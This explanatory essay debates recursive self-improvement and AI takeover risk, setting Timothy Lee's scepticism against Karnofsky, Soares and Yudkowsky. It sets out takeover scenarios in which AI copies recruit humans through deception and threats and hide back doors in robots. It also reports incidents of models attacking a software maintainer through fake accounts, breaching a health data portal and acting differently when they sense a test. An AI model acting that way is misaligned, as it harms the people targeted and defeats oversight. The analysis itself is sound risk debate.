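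If the estimate is roughly right, it partly supports each side. Eight times as much code has produced only about twice the progress, as one would expect if other parts of the work were holding research back. But Lee predicted in 2024 that each generation of technology would make the next "a little bit easier" to create, and a doubled pace is more than that. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz puts this several months ahead of the AI 2027 timeline. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that a simple extrapolation suggests full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away.

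A doubled pace is still not an explosion, and one doubling can't show whether r is above or below 1.

Time horizons raise the same difficulty. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours, for public models, on a new set of harder tasks. The older trend was a doubling every seven months. In January, Cotra had guessed that the time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, thought her forecast much too conservative. Her January forecast now looks fairly close, though METR has since changed the tasks.

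These are mostly tasks with answers that a computer can check. The same update found AI much weaker at work that requires judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

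OpenAI found similar unevenness in its own research. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that when the company gave its agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, they completed 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

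Anthropic's experiments suggest what AI can do once a person has set the goal. In one recurring test, a model has to make a small training program run faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster, and by April 2026 Claude could make it 52 times faster. In another experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

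### Can AI learn to choose the experiments?

Much of the remaining disagreement is about research judgement, which means knowing which problems to work on, which results to trust and when to give up. Anthropic argues that this may matter less than people think. It says that ideas that change the field arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. The company also sees signs that Claude's judgement is improving. In 129 cases where a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, it asked Claude to suggest the next step instead. A second copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, preferred the model's suggestion 64% of the time. That isn't very strong evidence, since Anthropic picked cases where the human had chosen badly.

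Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Karpathy in 2025, now expects superintelligence by 2030. He agrees that current models are worse than people at almost everything, but thinks AI research is unusually easy to automate because it offers many ways to measure success. A researcher can check how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, or how quickly it learns an unfamiliar video game. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) adds that good methods tend to spread beyond their original purpose. For example, researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation.

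One of his critics, Cindy Wu, replies that finding a measure that a model can't game is most of the work. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) likewise argues that automating AI research isn't enough to produce superintelligence. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it.

Patel and a Princeton student compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training, the stage when a model learns from a huge body of text, than better model designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from better filtering and better synthetic data. Lee found Llama doing both kinds of work in 2024, and took this as evidence that self-improvement was already under way and nothing to be alarmed about. But if Patel is right, AI was already helping with one of the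 main sources of progress.

The researcher Nathan Lambert is closer to Lee. In *Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026), he argues that self-improvement is real but won't lead to a fast takeoff. He gives three reasons in *Where I stand on RSI* (Lambert, 2026): the research that AI can automate is too narrow, adding more agents brings diminishing returns, and models depend on resources and company politics that AI can do little to speed up. Since each advance takes exponentially more resources than the last, he expects AI mainly to keep progress going rather than make it explode. He accepts that designing and testing experiments could soon be ten times faster, but doubts that forming hypotheses and building intuition will speed up as much.

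Specialists disagree about how long that will remain true. Lambert had an AI model summarise the forecasts that three researchers gave on Patel's podcast. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, thought AI would make researchers ten times as productive in about two years. Charlie O'Neill thought this would take five to ten years, because deciding which experiment to run next would remain slow. Schulman also expected AI to surpass top experts at all computer-based work within three or four years. If so, human oversight would last the "many years" Lee expects only if people chose to keep it.

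Lambert calls himself a moderate, but he endorses a forecast by the researcher Richard Ngo, who expects much faster change than Lee does. Ngo expects no superintelligence within eight years, yet thinks events will move so fast that people who predicted it would arrive sooner will seem to have been right.

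## Why does Lee think AI will not take over the world?

Lee doubts that AI would take over the world even if it became more intelligent than people. In a 2023 essay for Understanding AI, he wrote that it is "not so obvious" that superior intelligence would lead to world domination, because ruling the world also takes "manpower, infrastructure, natural resources, and so forth". A rogue AI would start with none of these. He was answering people he calls singularists, who expect a fast takeoff to end in an AI takeover.

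One of Lee's main examples is a 2015 attack in which Russian hackers shut down part of Ukraine's electrical grid. The engineers who ran the grid bypassed the computers and restored power within a few hours. He told Faster, Please! that hackers have very rarely caused big physical problems.

The engineers succeeded because they could still operate the grid by hand. They might have failed if the grid had been more automated or if the hackers had attacked everything at once. So the example is reassuring mainly where people have kept some manual control.

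In a 2023 passage that he quoted a year later in Understanding AI's *Six principles for thinking about AI risk*, Lee argued that intelligence gave humanity power mainly by letting people form larger and more complex societies. Some people could then specialise in mining and metalworking, and today thousands of specialists build things like aircraft carriers and satellites. People who fear a takeover often point out that human intelligence gave us power over chimpanzees, but Lee thinks this leaves out the role of society. A single brilliant AI would have no society of specialists behind it, though many copies might divide the work among themselves.

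### Friends and rivals

Lee thinks an AI with no friends would be at "a huge disadvantage" in recruiting people to do its physical work. He made this argument in the comments on his November 2023 essay for Understanding AI, in response to singularists, who sometimes credit superintelligence with a "persuasiveness superpower". He wrote that people are easiest to persuade when they trust the speaker and feel a connection, and that meeting face to face works better than a phone call, which works better than text. If employees across a company started getting oddly specific questions from a stranger, he expected the company to notice and tell them to stop answering.

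One reader asked whether large organisations had really done so well against phishing, in which criminals send messages posing as someone trustworthy. An AI may not seem like a stranger to people either, now that many of them talk to chatbots every day.

Another reader suggested that an AI wouldn't have to persuade many people. Workers in an Amazon warehouse already pack whatever the computer tells them to, so an AI that controlled the warehouse could send anything anywhere, and one that controlled Google Maps could create traffic jams. Lee thought these were good examples, but he had trouble seeing how they could lead to taking over the world. "But maybe I'm not thinking about it hard enough," he added.

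Lee also doubts that one AI would get far enough ahead of the others to take over. In his November 2023 essay, he predicts "a pluralistic and competitive economy" much like today's, instead of a "singleton", a single system that controls everything. If one AI turned hostile, people could use others to defend themselves.

### A trillion dollars and a million workers

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky describes a takeover that doesn't require superintelligence. Using estimates by Cotra, he calculates that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. The number of copies would be more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves.

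The copies could earn money, rent more computers and recruit human allies through deception, threats or promises. The allies would then buy property for an "AI headquarters". Because people would officially own it, the authorities might find the danger hard to detect. From there the AIs could develop weapons until they could defeat everyone else.

Lee knew about this post when he wrote his 2023 essay but left it out for lack of space. When a reader brought it up, he asked them to imagine an AI that has a trillion dollars and the virtual equivalent of a million workers, and wants to build enough military equipment to "overpower civilization". Almost anywhere in the developed world, he argued, the AI would need a permit for a large factory, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive and find out what the factory was for. It would also have to recruit many people with the right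 skills, who would work out that they were building killer robots, and some would tell the government.

The AI could try a remote Pacific island instead, but it might spend years building ports and airports before it could start on the factories, and workers would be even harder to find. The US government would probably notice many deliveries to a previously uninhabited island. Small secret workshops around the world could make small arms, but a global war requires heavy equipment. Lee concluded that anyone who tried this without a state behind them would be "noticed and stopped long before it becomes a global threat".

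This is a good reply to the idea of an AI that builds an army from nothing. But Karnofsky also describes AIs that take over existing weapons, release a biological weapon, or hide back doors in robots that companies manufacture. They might also make a deal with a government, which could build the factories openly.

Karnofsky doesn't think competition between AI companies would help much. He argues that if AIs have different goals from ours and are willing to cooperate with one another, the danger depends on how many there are and what they control, not on which company made them. Lee's plural economy is therefore reassuring only if rival AIs would rather side with their users than with each other. They might, if their goals were very different from one another's. But AI companies train their models in similar ways, so the models could also go wrong in similar ways.

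Karnofsky's scenario needs only human-level AI in very large numbers, which is one reason to take seriously a doubt raised by the economics blogger Noah Smith (2026). In *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, Smith writes that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco is about whether recursive self-improvement is near, and whether to slow AI down to prevent an explosion. He has grown sceptical that this is the right discussion to have. If he is right, Lee could be right that there will be no explosion and still be wrong about safety, because AI systems with the wrong goals would be dangerous even if they came to run factories, markets and armies gradually.

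### Could a superintelligence build its own factories?

Soares thinks an AI would build whatever infrastructure it lacked. In The Great Simplification's *TGS 203 Nate Soares Transcript* (2025), he describes AIs that think 10,000 times faster than people, copy themselves, never sleep, and develop their own technology to pursue a goal nobody wanted. He says the "most likely outcome is that we don't survive that."

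Lee's case starts with alignment. Bensinger, Soares and their colleagues argue that a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, and very likely the wrong ones. They also expect AI to move quickly from human level to far beyond it. In the board game Go, AI took a year to progress from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky suggest how a superintelligence could manage without permits or recruits. They describe trees as self-replicating factories that turn air into wood. Their "best wild guess" is that a superintelligence would need less than a week to understand DNA well enough to design its own living things, which could serve as its factories.

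*The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, Understanding AI's review of Soares and Yudkowsky's book, closely follows the arguments of Lee's earlier essays. The reviewer expects AI to advance fast enough over the next decade that people should take superhuman systems seriously, and agrees with them that developers won't be able to make AI follow human instructions predictably. But the reviewer doesn't think such an AI would become powerful enough to kill everyone. Soares and Yudkowsky argue that nobody can predict in detail what training will produce, because engineers grow AI rather than design it. The reviewer replies that living organisms, wars and elections are just as hard to predict, so even a superintelligence would need real-world tests, as Lee had argued about rockets.

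One commenter at Understanding AI answered by citing the writer Gwern's argument that people can control an unstable system without predicting it far ahead. The plasma in a fusion reactor is chaotic, for example, but fast automatic corrections keep it in place. This is a good point, but it applies only to an AI that already has the equipment to watch a system and intervene in it.

The review also points out that Enrico Fermi and Alan Turing helped the Allies win the Second World War without gaining much political power. Less brilliant politicians stayed in charge because only governments had the resources to enrich uranium or intercept German messages. But Fermi and Turing weren't trying to overthrow anybody. Their example shows that very clever people can work for less clever leaders when both want the same thing, whereas Soares worries that an AI would want something else.

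The reviewer also draws a comparison with chess, where a beginner can hold off the best computer program by playing the moves a second copy recommends. People could likewise ask other AI models for help against a rogue one, so the rogue AI would have to be much smarter than "humans advised by the second-best AI" to win. This is hard to reconcile with the reviewer's view of alignment, because if developers can't make AI follow instructions predictably, people may not be able to trust the second-best AI either.

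### Guarding the physical world

Lee grants that AI could be dangerous. In 2023 he accepted that a rogue AI might kill everyone if somebody connected nuclear missiles to the internet, and that AI might help somebody create a deadly new virus. He also thought one of the most plausible existential risks was "a literal Skynet scenario", after the military computer in the *Terminator* films. In this scenario, armies would build increasingly automated drones and other killer robots, and the control systems would go rogue or be taken over by hackers.

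Lee wants to protect physical systems rather than restrict AI models. He wants governments to regulate biology laboratories so that no automated system can order a pathogen. He also thinks power plants and pipelines should run on separate networks, with human workers on site, and militaries should keep people in control of their weapons. According to Understanding AI, these precautions would also help against terrorists and foreign governments. In 2023, Lee thought it was too soon to regulate AI itself because he didn't know what test would show that a model was dangerous. Soares, by contrast, wants a binding freeze on most advanced AI research, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

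One reader of Understanding AI compared Lee's remedy to burning the bed in case there is a monster under it. The reader argued that keeping AI out of the physical world would sacrifice a lot of productivity, and that alignment would cost less if researchers could make it work. But the cost depends on how far the remedy goes. Taking a pipeline off the internet is probably cheap, and worth doing anyway because of human hackers. Banning AI from cars and factories would be extremely expensive, but Lee asked only for rules to make robots and self-driving cars safe and hard to hijack. He expects driverless cars to spread widely, though, so there will be more of them to protect.

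A commenter on Lee's 2024 Understanding AI essay wished "best of luck" to anyone who kept humans in the loop while competitors gained an advantage by removing them. Lee had conceded much of this in 2023, when he called it "totally plausible" that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned against them. He also admitted that they might lack the foresight and discipline to avoid this. When another reader asked why a takeover had to be fast, Lee answered that his essay was about whether a fast one was plausible. His forecast is partly advice because it assumes that people will keep control of weapons and infrastructure.

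A commenter on the November 2023 essay in Understanding AI objected more generally that Lee's failure to think of a winning plan for a superintelligence doesn't show that there isn't one. The commenter had no idea how the chess champion Magnus Carlsen would beat him, but was sure that Carlsen would. Lee had admitted in his reply about Karnofsky that a superintelligent AI "might think of something I can't". The review's answer is that chess players start with equal pieces, while a rogue AI would start far behind. Carlsen would probably lose to a decent amateur if he began without most of his pieces. But nobody knows how large a handicap would be enough against a superintelligence, and the handicap shrinks as people give AI more to control.

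The commenter also argued that even a small risk is too large. A 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people equals 80 million expected deaths, and NASA tracks asteroids whose chance of hitting Earth in the next century is as low as 0.00001%. So showing that a takeover is unlikely isn't enough. But the calculation doesn't establish that the risk is 1%, or what to do about it. A measure that cut the risk from 1% to 0.9% would save 8 million expected lives, which is an argument for Lee's precautions as well as for Soares's freeze.

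### The evidence from 2026

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 access to the internet with its safeguards against hacking switched off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. The institute says no harm resulted. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), it describes replaying the scenario. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person didn't make it attack less often, even though, when asked separately, it often said such an attack would be harmful. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

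Lee expected an AI with no friends to have trouble winning people over, but this one made up friends. The incident shows that a model can recognise that an action is harmful and take it anyway, which supports Soares's concern about alignment more than his account of how an AI would win. It doesn't show that the pressure worked, or that the model was seeking lasting power over anyone. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but their output also stated more often that they were being tested, so their behaviour outside a test is hard to predict.

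A month earlier, an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody told the government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

The minor effects fit Lee's view that breaking into a computer is a long way from controlling a country. The delay fits less well, because his reply to Karnofsky relied on governments noticing. A robot factory would be much harder to miss than a breach of a data portal. But the early stages of Karnofsky's scenario, in which AIs exploit security holes and send money to outside accounts, would look more like the breach.

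The best evidence on engineered viruses favours Lee, but it is already becoming outdated. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks, which fits Lee's argument that knowledge is of limited use without practical experience. But the trial used models from mid-2025, and newer ones are much more capable. A trained biologist would also need less help with the practical work than a novice, and might benefit more from an AI's advice.
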